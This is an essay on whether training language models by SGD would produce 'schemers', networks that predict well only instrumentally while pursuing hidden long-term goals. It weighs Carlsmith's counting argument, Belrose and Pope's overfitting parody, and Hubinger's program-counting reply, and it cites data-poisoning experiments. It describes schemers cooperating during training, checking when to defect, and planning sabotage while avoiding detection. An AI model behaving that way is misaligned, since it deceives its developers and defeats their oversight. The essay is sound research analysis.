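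Published figures are of the same order. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 3.5 million steps for one language model and 2 million for another, so 100 steps would be 0.003 percent of the first run and 0.005 percent of the second. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million. That implies at least about 350,000 steps, so 100 steps would be at most about 0.03 percent of the run.

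Steps are an awkward unit for measuring selection, however. Both LLM-jp-4 models trained on about 10.5 trillion tokens, and their step counts differ only because their batch sizes do. The effect of a step also depends on which goals it removes. If each step removes half the scheming goals and half the others, the ratio of scheming goals to others remains 2^100 to one. For 100 steps to reduce it to one to one, each must remove half the scheming goals and none of the others, which is possible only if the two kinds of network differ in a way that affects training.

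### Two ways simplicity and speed could matter

Schemers might differ from other models in how simple their goals are and how much reasoning they need. Carlsmith separates two ways such differences could affect which model SGD selects. In the "contributors to reward" frame, they matter only if they change the reward. For example, a simpler goal might take fewer parameters to store, and the network could use the spare ones to do better at its task. In the "extra criteria" frame, SGD favours simplicity or speed regardless of its effect on reward, so it might select a schemer with a simple goal over another model with the same reward, or even one with slightly higher reward if the preference were strong enough.

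In the odds formula given earlier, reward belongs in the term for how well each kind of goal fits the data, and an extra preference belongs in the prior weights. Hubinger told Carlsmith that the two frames are views of the same question, if the constants are right. Carlsmith was not convinced that this makes the distinction irrelevant. He compares SGD to someone buying a house who searches very hard for the lowest price and also has other criteria that nobody understands well. Carlsmith would look mainly at the prices to predict which house this person buys.

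The extra-criteria frame can lead to odd predictions. If SGD strongly favours simple goals and the path it takes doesn't matter, it should produce a schemer with an extremely simple goal, whatever the model was trained on. Carlsmith's example is a model trained entirely on collecting gold coins that ends up with the goal of maximizing hydrogen, because that is the simplest long-term goal. He is sceptical of such predictions. People who worry about scheming usually imagine goals with some connection to training, such as getting gold things over all time. But if relevance to training makes a goal simpler for a network to adopt, it should also make the goal that training rewards simpler to adopt.

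### How small a difference in loss would cancel the count

The constants Hubinger mentioned are easy to work out if training behaves like exact Bayesian updating. Suppose that networks with outcome goals outnumber those with prediction goals by 2^100 to one, and that every network has the same prior weight. Suppose also that the networks with outcome goals have a slightly higher loss, by an average of δ nats per token. A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. After N tokens,

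odds of outcome goal to prediction goal = 2^100 × e^(−Nδ)

The odds are even when Nδ = 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3. For 15 trillion tokens, this gives

δ = 69.3 / (15 × 10^12) ≈ 4.6 × 10^−12 nats per token

*DeepSeek-V4* reports training its larger model on 33 trillion tokens. With that many tokens, the difference needed falls to about 2.1 × 10^−12, and twice that difference would give odds of 2^100 to one in favour of prediction goals.

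The disadvantage can be concentrated in a small part of the text. Two networks could make identical predictions except at 100 of the 33 trillion tokens, where the first gives the correct token half the probability that the second does. The first network then loses one bit at each of these tokens, or 100 bits in total, which is enough to cancel the advantage. A probability 1 percent lower at about 6,900 tokens would have the same effect.

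Conversely, if networks with outcome goals predicted better by 2.1 × 10^−12 nats per token, the odds in their favour would rise from 2^100 to 2^200. Exact Bayesian training on this much text would make the count nearly irrelevant unless the two kinds of network had almost identical accuracy.

### Why SGD need not be so sensitive

Actual training is probably much less sensitive than this. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) say that training real networks probably does not sample from the Bayesian posterior, meaning the prior updated on the data. A noisier relative of SGD would sample from it in principle, but would take unrealistically long to explore the possibilities. SGD has the same problem, and it also departs from the posterior on small scales within parameter space.

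Step sizes also matter. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) analyses SGD with a constant step size, which moves towards an optimum and then keeps moving around near it. With suitable settings, the parameter values it visits approximate a posterior. Ordinary SGD instead reduces its step size and settles at the optimum. DeepSeek-AI likewise reduced the step size tenfold near the end of training, and it used Muon and AdamW rather than plain SGD.

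Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, treat the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that SGD settles locally into a tempered version of the posterior, limited by which regions of parameter space it can reach. Tempering means raising probabilities to some power, which can make the data count for more or less than in exact updating. With an invented power of one ten-thousandth, for example, 33 trillion tokens would count as only 3.3 billion, and the loss difference needed to cancel 2^100 would rise to about 2.1 × 10^−8 nats per token. Their derivation assumes large batches and doesn't cover the case where SGD never reaches the region containing the better predictors.

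The experiments by Mingard and colleagues mentioned earlier offer some support for a Bayesian picture. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) concludes that SGD behaves "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser", with smaller differences that depend on the optimizer. That could be true even if SGD were insensitive to differences of a few trillionths of a nat. SGD also follows the slope of the loss from the network's current position and never compares a finished schemer with a finished predictor, so a slightly better network elsewhere has no effect unless that slope leads towards it.

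### What scheming would cost a predictor

Whether there is any difference in loss depends partly on the extra reasoning that slows a schemer down. Carlsmith notes that a schemer has to decide to cooperate and then keep checking whether to stop, which may be harder if developers set traps. If it sabotages anything in the meantime, it must also plan the sabotage and avoid getting caught. But sabotage is optional, and in pretraining it could only mean making worse predictions, which would raise the loss directly.

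Carlsmith roughly estimates how much of a network's computation the decision to cooperate would take. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the network doesn't start its task until it has decided, about 0.1 percent of its computation goes on scheming. Some current models are much shallower. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers, or 610 steps at the same rate of ten per layer, so a ten-step decision would take up 1.6 percent of them.

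Neither percentage translates directly into a loss, but even a tiny effect on the loss would be large compared with the differences calculated above. If the extra reasoning raised the loss by a millionth of a nat per token, the increase would be nearly 500,000 times the difference that cancels a 2^100 advantage after 33 trillion tokens.

A schemer might save parameters by having a simpler goal. Carlsmith estimates the largest possible saving by assuming that a trillion-parameter model uses at most 1 percent of its capacity to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001 percent of the model. The actual saving should be far smaller, since a schemer also has to understand what training rewards. A network with 2^50 concepts can label each with 50 bits, so at one parameter per bit, using one concept as a goal rather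 than another might save about 50 parameters.

In pretraining, a schemer's goal may be no simpler than the prediction goal if, as Hubinger and his co-authors argue, the prediction goal is itself short. Carlsmith doesn't see why prediction error should be much simpler than reward. His best guess is that the extra reasoning hurts a schemer more than a simpler goal helps it. He compares 0.1 percent of the computation for the reasoning with 0.0001 percent of the parameters for the goal, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

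The reasoning might nevertheless not impair prediction. Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the network must finish deciding before it starts on its task, but he acknowledges that it could do some of both in parallel. A network could begin working out the next token in its first layer and think about paperclips at the same time, as long as it reached a decision before producing an output. This would add no sequential steps, but it would use some capacity that could otherwise help with prediction. Prediction would be unaffected only if that capacity would otherwise be idle, or if the network reused machinery it already needed for predicting people who plan.

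Remembering an earlier decision would be of limited help. Most language models are transformers, and in a standard transformer, what one layer works out at an earlier token is available only to higher layers at later tokens. If the network reaches a decision in the tenth layer, it therefore can't use that decision before the eleventh layer at a later token. It also can't read notes of its own during pretraining, because its input is always the training text.

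The network could instead store the conclusion "predict well" permanently in its weights. Carlsmith points out that this uses parameters, as storing a goal does, and that SGD might then keep the conclusion and remove the goal that led to it. The network would still predict well, but it would no longer be one of the schemers in the count.

Another possible disadvantage concerns habits rather than reasoning time. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever people stacking bricks for a million years. One loves stacking bricks, and the other does it for money to spend on making paperclips. The first would probably develop more tastes and rules of thumb that help with bricks. A network with a prediction goal might likewise devote more of its machinery to details of text. Carlsmith finds this speculative and gives it little weight, partly because people often work very effectively for money.

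He also doubts that training is precise enough for such small differences to matter. The choice of when to stop training, for instance, could easily have a larger effect. This weakens both the argument against scheming based on speed and the argument for it based on simple goals. Carlsmith takes the hazy counting argument most seriously of these arguments, and describes it as mainly a move towards agnosticism about what SGD tends to produce.

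### When behaviour does not separate the goals

The behavioral selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris published in December 2025, combines implicit priors over motivations with selection for behaviour. A later post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, explains the selection part with a causal graph of how a "cognitive pattern" inside an AI leads to actions, how those actions affect training, and whether the pattern still influences behaviour after deployment. Patterns whose actions do more to preserve them are more likely to last.

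Three kinds of pattern do well by this standard. A fitness-seeker has the goal of being selected, or of getting something closely tied to selection, such as reward. A schemer aims to be selected in order to gain the power to pursue some other long-term goal. A kludge has a collection of narrower aims that happened to work in training. In a network trained only to predict, these would roughly correspond to a prediction goal, an outcome goal and a set of habits for handling text.

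If only one way of behaving is best, the best patterns of all three kinds behave identically in training. The post explicitly assumes this, and the assumption fits pretraining well because only one set of probabilities minimizes the expected loss for each context. Real networks don't reach that minimum, so their losses could still differ slightly.

The post also notes that the model leaves out, among other things, the particular routes by which motivations arise and the effects of an AI reflecting on its own motivations. It suggests that reflection might be the dominant cause. Reflection seems less relevant to pretraining, where a network only predicts text that people have written, than to later stages, where it can reason at length and act on its conclusions.

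If the two kinds of network in Carlsmith's example made identical predictions, training would therefore not change the advantage of 2^100, unless the average scheming goal began with less weight than the average alternative.

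## The overfitting parody of Belrose and Pope, which counts functions

Carlsmith made up his figure of 2^100 schemers for every non-schemer. For some learning problems, though, we can calculate exactly how many solutions fit the training data and how many of those are bad. Belrose and Pope did this in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (February 2024). They chose a problem where researchers already know how training turns out, and the count predicts the wrong outcome.

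### The same argument, applied to memorizing

A network overfits if it does well on its training data and badly on new data, for instance because it has memorized the answers. Belrose and Pope point out that a counting argument would predict overfitting every time. A network that generalizes has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on data it hasn't seen. There are therefore "more" networks that overfit, so SGD should select one. Networks usually do generalize, so something is wrong with the argument, and the argument for scheming has the same form.

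Before deep learning, many researchers took this reasoning seriously and assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. A popular 2006 textbook illustrates the worry with polynomial curves. Infinitely many polynomials of high enough degree pass through a given set of points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting other points.

The worked example in the essay is the addition of two numbers of up to four digits. Each number can be anything from 0 to 9,999, so there are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. A function gives one answer to each problem, so the number of functions is

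19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828

Suppose training uses 992 of the problems. A function that gets all of them right can still give any answer to the other 99,999,008, which leaves

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561

The training data have eliminated all but about one function in 10^4,267, but the exponent of the number left has hardly changed. Only one of the remaining functions adds correctly everywhere. A typical one gets about 5,000 of the nearly 100 million new problems right, by luck. Belrose and Pope found that standard software could not compute the share that gets more than half right, but using logarithms gives roughly 10^−185,000,000. If every remaining function were equally likely, training would never produce a network that can add.

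The figure of 992 comes from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), who trained a small transformer on sets of 144 to 1,008 addition problems. Averaged over more than 1,000 runs at each size, performance on new problems starts to improve much faster at around 415 training problems. They measured cross-entropy rather than the share of correct answers, so it is unclear how close the networks came to perfect addition. But a function drawn at random from those that fit the training problems would do no better than chance on new ones, whether it had fitted 144 problems or 1,008.

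### Functions the network could not compute

Nearly all of the 10^430,100,828 functions are ones this network could not compute with any weights. Going by its published dimensions, the transformer has roughly 200,000 weights. At 32 bits each, they can be set in at most 2^6,400,000 ways, or about 10^1,900,000, and each setting computes one function. The number of functions counted also depends on which answers are allowed. A network that writes its answer as five digits could give an impossible sum such as 73,204, and including such answers raises it to 10^500,000,000.

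A defender of counting could say that networks generalize because they can't represent the bad functions. For addition this is implausible, since storing 992 answers takes only about 14,000 bits and the weights hold millions. Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment from Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland that produced bad networks on purpose. Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, "poisoned" the training of image classifiers and other small networks by adding a second term to the loss:

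loss = (1 − β) × average of −log p over the training examples + β × average of −log(1 − p) over the poison examples

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, and β is the share of poison examples in each batch. The first term is the ordinary loss. The second term shrinks as the network gives less probability to the correct labels of the poison examples. These examples come from the same source as the training data, and a large enough network can bring both terms close to zero.

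On a toy problem with two classes of points arranged in a spiral, ordinary training gave 98.5 percent accuracy on new points. The poisoned networks fitted the training points almost perfectly but got less than 53 percent of new points right, and guessing would get 50 percent. On photographs of house numbers, both kinds of network classified every training image correctly, but the ordinary one got 97.1 percent of new images right and the poisoned one 28.2 percent. Belrose and Pope describe the poisoned networks as no better than chance, which is true of the spiral but not of the house numbers, where guessing among ten digits would get about 10 percent.

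Bad solutions were also easy to reach. Huang and colleagues started poisoned training from points along the path that SGD had taken on the spiral problem, and found bad solutions close to each point, although ordinary SGD had not converged to any of them.

Their explanation is also a kind of count, but it measures volume in parameter space instead of counting functions. From each solution they moved in 3,000 random directions and measured how far they could go before the training loss rose above 0.1. For the house numbers, the region around a good solution had at least 10,000 orders of magnitude more volume than the region around a bad one. A small difference in width can produce this gap because it multiplies over every parameter. In a network with 270,000 parameters, a region 10 percent wider in every direction has 1.1^270,000, or about 10^11,000, times the volume.

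They also compared a neural network with a linear model that had slightly more parameters. Both fitted 50,000 training photographs perfectly. On new photographs, the neural network scored 92 percent and the linear model 49 percent. So some models with more parameters than data do overfit, and we can't tell which ones will just from knowing that bad solutions exist. The way parameters map to functions matters. The choice of optimizer seems to matter less, since 13 training methods all produced networks that generalized far better than the linear model.

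### What the bias favours

Belrose and Pope say that deep learning has a strong bias towards networks that generalize the way people want, because otherwise it would have no economic value. One commenter objected that the bias can hardly depend on what people want. When a network generalizes badly, developers guess what was missing from the data, add it and train again, so the successes partly reflect the developers' skill at predicting the bias.

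Experiments with small datasets support the commenter. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the poisoning experiment on handwritten digits and small photographs, using extra examples with wrong labels. The poisoned solutions again occupied less parameter space, with a few exceptions on the photographs when there was little poison. But Fan and colleagues also measured the regions around networks trained on a lot of correctly labelled data, using the loss on only a small part of those data. These regions were smaller than those around networks trained on the small part alone, even though the networks trained on more data generalized far better.

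With little data, the largest regions belong to networks that do badly on new examples, and training finds those networks. More data shrinks these regions faster than it shrinks the regions of networks that do well. Volume is therefore a better predictor of what training will produce than the number of functions is, but a network with a large volume may still not be what anybody wanted.

### Bertrand's chord

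Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference. They say the principle works for coins and dice because people make them so that each side comes up equally often. Even for a die, it gives wrong answers if one divides the outcomes differently. If we applied it to every orientation in space, we would expect dice to often come to rest tilted on an edge or a corner. And if we applied it to just two outcomes, that something happens or that it doesn't, everything would have a probability of one half.

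One of the paradoxes they mention is Bertrand's. Draw a circle of radius 1 and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on it. A randomly picked chord may be longer or shorter than the triangle's sides, and the probability that it is longer depends on how one picks it:

- Choose two random points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners cut the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
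- Choose a random radius and a random point along it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is 1/2 from the centre, so the chord is longer if the point lies on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Choose a random point inside the circle and make it the midpoint of the chord. The chord is longer if the point lies within 1/2 of the centre, and that inner circle has a quarter of the total area. The probability is 1/4.

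The event is the same in each case, since a chord is longer than a side exactly when it passes within 1/2 of the centre. The procedures give different weights to the possible distances. Treating all possibilities equally therefore still involves a choice of weights, because one first has to decide what the possibilities are.

The short May 2026 post on counting arguments mentioned earlier applies this paradox to AI. It compares a list of possible goals to a map projection on which Greenland looks almost as large as Africa. A trained network is far more complicated than its goal, so the fraction of listed goals that are of a given kind may be very different from the fraction of networks that have goals of that kind.

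A commenter replied that minds that value human happiness would be a tiny share of the possibilities on almost any way of dividing them. The post's author answered that this is a counting argument about counting arguments. The commenter then proposed a more definite set of possibilities, namely every possible setting of an enormous transformer's weights. The author thought this a more reasonable place to start but still not enough to predict what training selects. Presumably very few of the DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet legs are common among clever animals. The author takes a milder position than Belrose and Pope, accepting counting arguments as some evidence but giving them less weight the further they are from how developers train systems.

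The paradox has an answer once someone specifies how the chord is drawn. Developers know how they draw a network's initial weights and how SGD updates them, but they can't yet calculate how often this process would produce a network with an outcome goal.

### Whether goals are basic enough

Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Belrose and Pope discuss Michael Huemer's rule that if one variable explains another, indifference may apply only to the explanatory variable. If a machine makes chords of a circle by spinning a pointer twice and joining the two points where it stops, those points explain where the chord's midpoint is. Huemer's rule therefore allows indifference over the points but not over the midpoints, and the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3.

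Huemer's rule could support the argument for scheming without supporting the one for memorizing. Suppose a network has a separate slot for its goal and general machinery that pursues whatever goal is in the slot. The goal would then explain the network's behaviour, so one might apply indifference to goals but not to answers on unseen addition problems. Belrose and Pope do not accept the rule, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it.

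Belrose and Pope doubt that SGD would build such a slot, because keeping goals separate from everything else is inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that machinery able to serve any goal must retain information that is useless for the current one and give up shortcuts that work only for a particular task. This seems plausible for a network whose training objective never changes. Predicting text rewards some flexibility, since the network has to continue documents by people with very different aims. But machinery for working out what a character in a story would do isn't a slot for the network's own goal, although training might turn it into one.

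If there is no slot, and goals are summaries of behaviour as Belrose and Pope believe, goals are harder to count. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about a frog that snaps at flies. Where nearly all small black dots are flies, snapping at dots and snapping at flies catch the same food, so evolution could not have selected one aim over the other. Fodor took this as a problem for the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope side with the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who replied that the frog has no aim that precise. On their view, two goals differ only if they would lead to different behaviour in some possible situation. Counting goals then means counting groups of functions, which brings back the problem with the addition example.

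A commenter objected to this account, saying that people seem to have goals in a sense that matters, and that some change to a person's brain would presumably make that person pursue something else. But even if there were a real slot for goals, Huemer's rule would not clearly support the count. SGD's changes to the weights explain what ends up in the slot, so indifference would have to apply to something more basic than goals, such as the initial weights.

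### Whether anyone was counting functions

Several people replied that the parody attacks an argument nobody makes, and commenters noted that Carlsmith did not endorse the strict version. Belrose and Pope respond by parodying his hazy version too: there seem to be many ways for a network to overfit and still do well in training, so without some further reason to expect otherwise, we should give substantial weight to overfitting.

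Expecting large networks to overfit would have been sensible before anyone had trained them. Tests on new data showed that this view was wrong, and Carlsmith's hazy version of the counting argument explicitly allows for further evidence. The parody shows that a hazy count can be badly mistaken, which is a reason to give it little weight. But no comparable test has settled the question of scheming.

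Another complaint was that earlier arguments for scheming use the terms "bits" and "complexity", so they can't have relied on weighting every function equally. Someone responded by quoting Hubinger's talk, which does begin with the question of how many models there are in each class. Hubinger agreed that counting functions is invalid but said he had meant programs or parameter settings, a reply that needs separate treatment.

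Alex Turner did not think this helped. In a memo inspired by a draft of the essay, he argued that the well-known counting arguments provide almost no evidence that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning will produce schemers. He doubted that these arguments could have been about parameters, since Hubinger agrees that nobody understands parameter space well enough to make such an argument properly. A repaired version would have to estimate how much of parameter space leads to scheming, and Turner said that anyone who could do this could probably also make fundamental contributions to the theory of why networks generalize. He also criticized two of his own papers, which he now considers irrelevant counting arguments.

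### Why memorizing loses, and whether scheming would

The comparison with overfitting holds only to the extent that a scheming network resembles a memorizing one. A memorizing network has to store its answers. Writing out 992 addition problems with their sums takes about 40,000 bits, probably far more than the ordinary rule for addition. A scheming predictor could instead use the same knowledge of language and the world as an honest predictor, plus a goal and some reasoning about training. Whatever makes memorizing unlikely may therefore do little to make scheming unlikely.

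Belrose and Pope have a second parody, aimed at people who appeal to simplicity. An overfitting network could do something very simple outside its training data, such as always answering zero, whereas a network that generalizes has to do something complicated. By this reasoning, overfitting is simpler and SGD should favour it. But "always answer zero" needs a list of 992 exceptions to fit the training data, and that list makes the function complicated. The parody therefore works against someone who looks only at behaviour outside the training set, but not against someone who compares whole networks.

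Belrose and Pope also give different kinds of reasons for doubting that training favours schemers. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would make long chains of if-then reasoning hard to implement. Networks also tend to learn functions whose outputs change only slightly when their inputs change slightly, while a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. And the part of the human brain that handles language doesn't pretend to model language while pursuing a hidden aim.

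The last of these is the closest to a network trained only to predict. But it is only one case, and a language area, unlike a schemer, doesn't have to understand the process that shapes it. The point about long chains of reasoning resembles Carlsmith's worry about the extra reasoning that scheming requires, and it would weaken if larger networks could do more reasoning internally. Belrose and Pope put the probability that future AI systems will scheme spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. These positive reasons would have to supply much of the support for a number that low, because showing that one argument for scheming fails would only return the probability to whatever the other considerations support.

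### Many ways to perform well in training

The argument has kept reappearing. The online resources for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, include a page on why an AI would aim at anything other than what it was trained for. Its answer is "there are many ways to perform well in training". In a later discussion under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader cited this as an example of the reasoning that the essay criticizes. If that reasoning were enough to show that training gives unwanted results, the reader argued, then image classifiers and speech synthesis shouldn't work either. Assistants taught to follow instructions with English examples can even follow instructions in other languages.

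Another participant answered that the argument has always assumed some weighting, and that most of the weight still falls on goals people don't want, whether goals are weighted by complexity or by one's best guess about what training favours. The first reader then asked what counting adds once the goals have weights. Most lottery tickets lose, so a given ticket probably loses, but only because every ticket has the same chance. After a biased coin lands heads in 600 of 1,000 flips, one can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is wrong. If all values were equally likely beforehand, about 95 percent of the probability now lies between 0.57 and 0.63, which is 6 percent of the range.

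The second participant replied that counting still works if one multiplies the number of possibilities by their relative probability. This is correct, and the odds formula given earlier does this. But the participant thereby concedes most of the point, because the claim that unwanted goals have most of the probability is a claim about neural networks, and neither participant offered measurements for or against it.

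Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares this way of thinking to creationism. Creationists calculate that a working protein is too improbable to arise by chance, ignoring that evolution proceeds by small steps from things that already work. The proteins for seeing red and green, for example, are about 96 percent alike, so one can evolve from the other. Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2008 essay by Yudkowsky that considers every mind describable in a trillion bits. A network with random weights and no training produces noise, and developers don't draw minds at random from that space but build each new system from human data and from what they learned with the last one.

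This is a good reply to anyone who infers danger from the number of possible minds. It is less effective against the argument about scheming, which compares only networks that have already done well in training. Small steps also don't guarantee a good solution. On the spiral problem, Huang and colleagues found bad solutions right beside the path that SGD followed. They argue that SGD avoided them because the bad regions were so small.

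### New text and the goals behind it

For a network trained only to predict text, the parody undermines premise 3 of the counting argument, the claim that training doesn't strongly favor either kind of goal. Training can favor one outcome strongly enough to overcome a ratio of 10^185,000,000 to one, so a list of outcome goals, however long, doesn't make an outcome goal probable. Networks that generalize are far more common than counting functions would suggest, but this doesn't show which kind of goal training favors, because an honest predictor and a scheming one would both generalize to new text.

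Enough new addition problems would expose every function that merely fitted the training set. New passages of ordinary text would not expose a scheming predictor, because it gives the same probabilities as an honest one until it sees an opportunity. Huang and colleagues could make bad networks and measure the space around them because a wrong label is easy to define. To repeat their experiment with goals, researchers would need a network that predicts text as well as an ordinary one but does so as a means to some other goal, and a way to confirm that it has that goal.

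## Hubinger's reply, which counts programs

The addition example makes the wrong prediction because it gives every function equal weight. Hubinger agrees that this weighting is a mistake. In a comment on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, he argued that a count of programs correctly predicts that networks will generalize, and that the same kind of count can still favour schemers.

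### A line and a list of points

Hubinger also turned his objection into an exercise. Some data points lie on a straight line, and a learner might either learn the line or memorize each point. The reader has to find the mistake in this argument:

1. There is only one way to implement a line.
2. A program that memorizes the points can give any values at all elsewhere, so there are very many ways to memorize.
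3. Memorizing therefore has more of the total probability than the line.
4. So the learner will memorize the points.

Hubinger thinks Belrose and Pope would reject the inference in step 3, but he accepts it and rejects step 1. Many different programs compute the same line, and one can keep making more by adding material that has no effect, such as code comments, to the shortest program.

Another commenter illustrated this with a network whose memory works like a one-megabyte file, or 8 million bits. In the example, every setting of those bits is equally likely. A lookup table of the training data takes up 4 million bits, while a program that computes the underlying rule needs only 1,000.

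| | Lookup table | Short program |
|---|---|---|
| Bits that must be right | 4,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Bits left free | 4,000,000 | 7,999,000 |
| Settings of the file | 2^4,000,000 | 2^7,999,000 |
| Different functions | up to 2^4,000,000 | 1 |

The free bits beside the lookup table can determine its answers to new questions, so each way of filling them may give a different function. The free bits after the short program have no effect. Counting functions therefore favours memorizing by up to 2^4,000,000 to one, while counting settings favours the short program by 2^3,999,000 to one, or about 10^1,203,819 to one.

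Doubling the file's size would add 8 million free bits to both columns and leave this ratio unchanged. The example therefore doesn't explain why larger networks usually generalize better than smaller ones. Hubinger's explanation is that a larger network can run algorithms that need more computation, so speed matters less and simplicity matters more in the choice among them.

### Coin flips on a program tape

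In a file of N bits, 2^(N−L) of the 2^N settings begin with any given program of L bits. The program's share is

2^(N−L) / 2^N = 2^−L

which doesn't depend on N. The file can therefore be as long as one likes, or even infinite. Applying this reasoning to an idealized computer gives the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff.

The derivation starts with a universal Turing machine, which can run any program that any computer can run. The machine reads its program from a tape, one bit at a time, and a fair coin determines each bit. Suppose 0110 is a complete program, so the machine stops reading after those four bits. The coin produces them with probability (1/2)^4, or 1/16. In general, a program of L bits has probability 2^−L, because each additional bit halves the probability.

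No complete program can be the beginning of a longer one, because the machine would already have stopped reading. Each tape therefore starts with at most one complete program, and the probabilities of all programs add up to no more than one. Several programs may produce the same output, so its weight is a sum:

weight of an output = sum of 2^−length over all programs that produce it

Some programs run forever without producing anything, so the weights add up to less than one. Dividing each weight by that sum turns the weights into ordinary probabilities.

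Suppose a toy machine has only four programs: 0, 10, 110 and 111. The programs 0 and 110 both print A, 10 prints B, and 111 never finishes. A's weight is the share of all tapes that start with 0 or 110, which is 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8. B's weight is the share that start with 10, which is 1/4. Dividing by their total, 7/8, gives A a probability of 5/7 and B a probability of 2/7. Most of A's weight comes from its shorter program, 0.

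The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate another using a translation program, so changing machines can change the length of something's shortest description by at most the length of a translator. But if the translator is 100 bits long, the weight can change by a factor of about 2^100, as large as the imbalance Carlsmith imagined between schemers and non-schemers.

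Hubinger acknowledges that someone has to choose the machine. Since real networks generalize well, he would choose one whose prior generalizes well too. This excludes machines on which memorizing is easy, but it probably leaves many others. Those could differ by tens of bits in how simple they make a given goal, while giving the same predictions about new text.

### Why the large advantage cancels for goals

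Hubinger applies the count to the three-part model from his talk, with n bits for the world model, m for the search procedure and x for the objective. He says this structure isn't very realistic but is enough to show how the argument works. As before, only the objective differs between a scheming predictor and an honest one, so the ratio of their weights is

2^−(n + m + x₁) / 2^−(n + m + x₂) = 2^(x₂ − x₁)

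The shared machinery doesn't affect this ratio, even if it takes a billion bits. Programs that implement the lookup table were outnumbered by a factor of 2^3,999,000 because they needed 3,999,000 more bits to be right, and a scheming network has no comparable disadvantage.

We therefore learn little about networks' goals from the fact that they don't memorize. Carlsmith made a related point in the same discussion by extending his restaurant example. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and Bob goes golfing. Someone who had guessed from these numbers that he would go to the cinema would have been wrong. But we learn little from this about where Bob eats, unless whatever drew him to golf also affects his choice of food.

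Carlsmith asks what the corresponding bias in SGD would be. If SGD is biased towards networks that behave similarly in training and afterwards, a schemer may qualify, because it pursues the same goal throughout. If SGD is biased towards simple networks, it would favour a schemer only if the schemer is simpler. Hubinger expects scheming mainly because networks don't overfit, since he considers scheming a simple strategy that accounts for a lot of data. He would worry much less about networks that tended to memorize. But a bias towards simplicity also favours an honest predictor if its goal is short.

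Hubinger then shows how schemers could win even if the simplest intended goal were simpler than every schemer's goal. In the version for text predictors, let a be the length of the prediction goal. Let l be the number of bits needed to make a goal a long-term outcome goal of any kind, and b the number of further bits that say which outcome. Hubinger assumes that l is less than a, and a is less than l + b. With the invented values l = 10, a = 20 and b = 30,

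prediction goal: 2^−20

one particular outcome goal: 2^−40

all 2^30 outcome goals together: 2^30 × 2^−40 = 2^−10

Each outcome goal has about a millionth of the prediction goal's weight, but together the outcome goals outweigh it by 1,024 to one. The b bits don't reduce the weight of the class, because every way of filling them produces some outcome goal. This expresses the unfinished specification Byrnes described in symbols.

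The result is sensitive to its assumptions. If only one in 1,024 fillings gave a goal that leads to good prediction, the odds would be even. If every filling worked but the prediction goal took 8 bits instead of 20, the odds would be four to one in favour of prediction. Hubinger notes that one could dispute whether l is less than a.

A commenter pointed out that the calculation allows only one goal that does well without scheming. A network's world model might represent many things that closely track reward, and each could serve as a goal. Hubinger agreed and said he had chosen the simplest formal version to show that the argument is consistent with what we know about generalization.

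All of this assumes that the network has a separate place for its goal. John Wentworth, another commenter, thinks a valid counting argument would first have to explain why training produces general-purpose search, a procedure that can work on many different problems. He suggests that such a procedure could compress many separate solutions, so it might appear for the same reason that networks generalize. But he doubts, with low confidence, that this holds for current architectures, and he thinks nobody understands search or the biases of networks well enough to formalize the argument.

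### Whether the weighting is a form of indifference

Belrose objected to calling the universal prior indifferent. She argued that giving programs exponentially less weight as they get longer is a substantive assumption, and that no probability distribution can give every infinite string of bits the same positive probability. Hubinger replied that the indifference is between 0 and 1 at each new bit, and that the exponential weighting follows from that. Belrose knew the derivation but still thought calling the prior indifferent was misleading, because the strong preference for short programs comes from the requirement that programs halt. She acknowledged that this part of the disagreement might be about words.

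Both descriptions are accurate. Flipping a fair coin applies indifference to bits, but it gives programs very unequal weights, just as choosing a chord by random endpoints does not make all midpoints equally likely. The weights would also be different on a different machine. The derivation provides a consistent set of weights, but no reason to think that neural networks follow them.

Belrose's more important objection is that deep learning adjusts the parameters of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through Turing machines or circuits of different lengths. Hubinger said that one could easily change the formalism to cover only programs of fixed size, and that he usually does. Belrose asked for an example.

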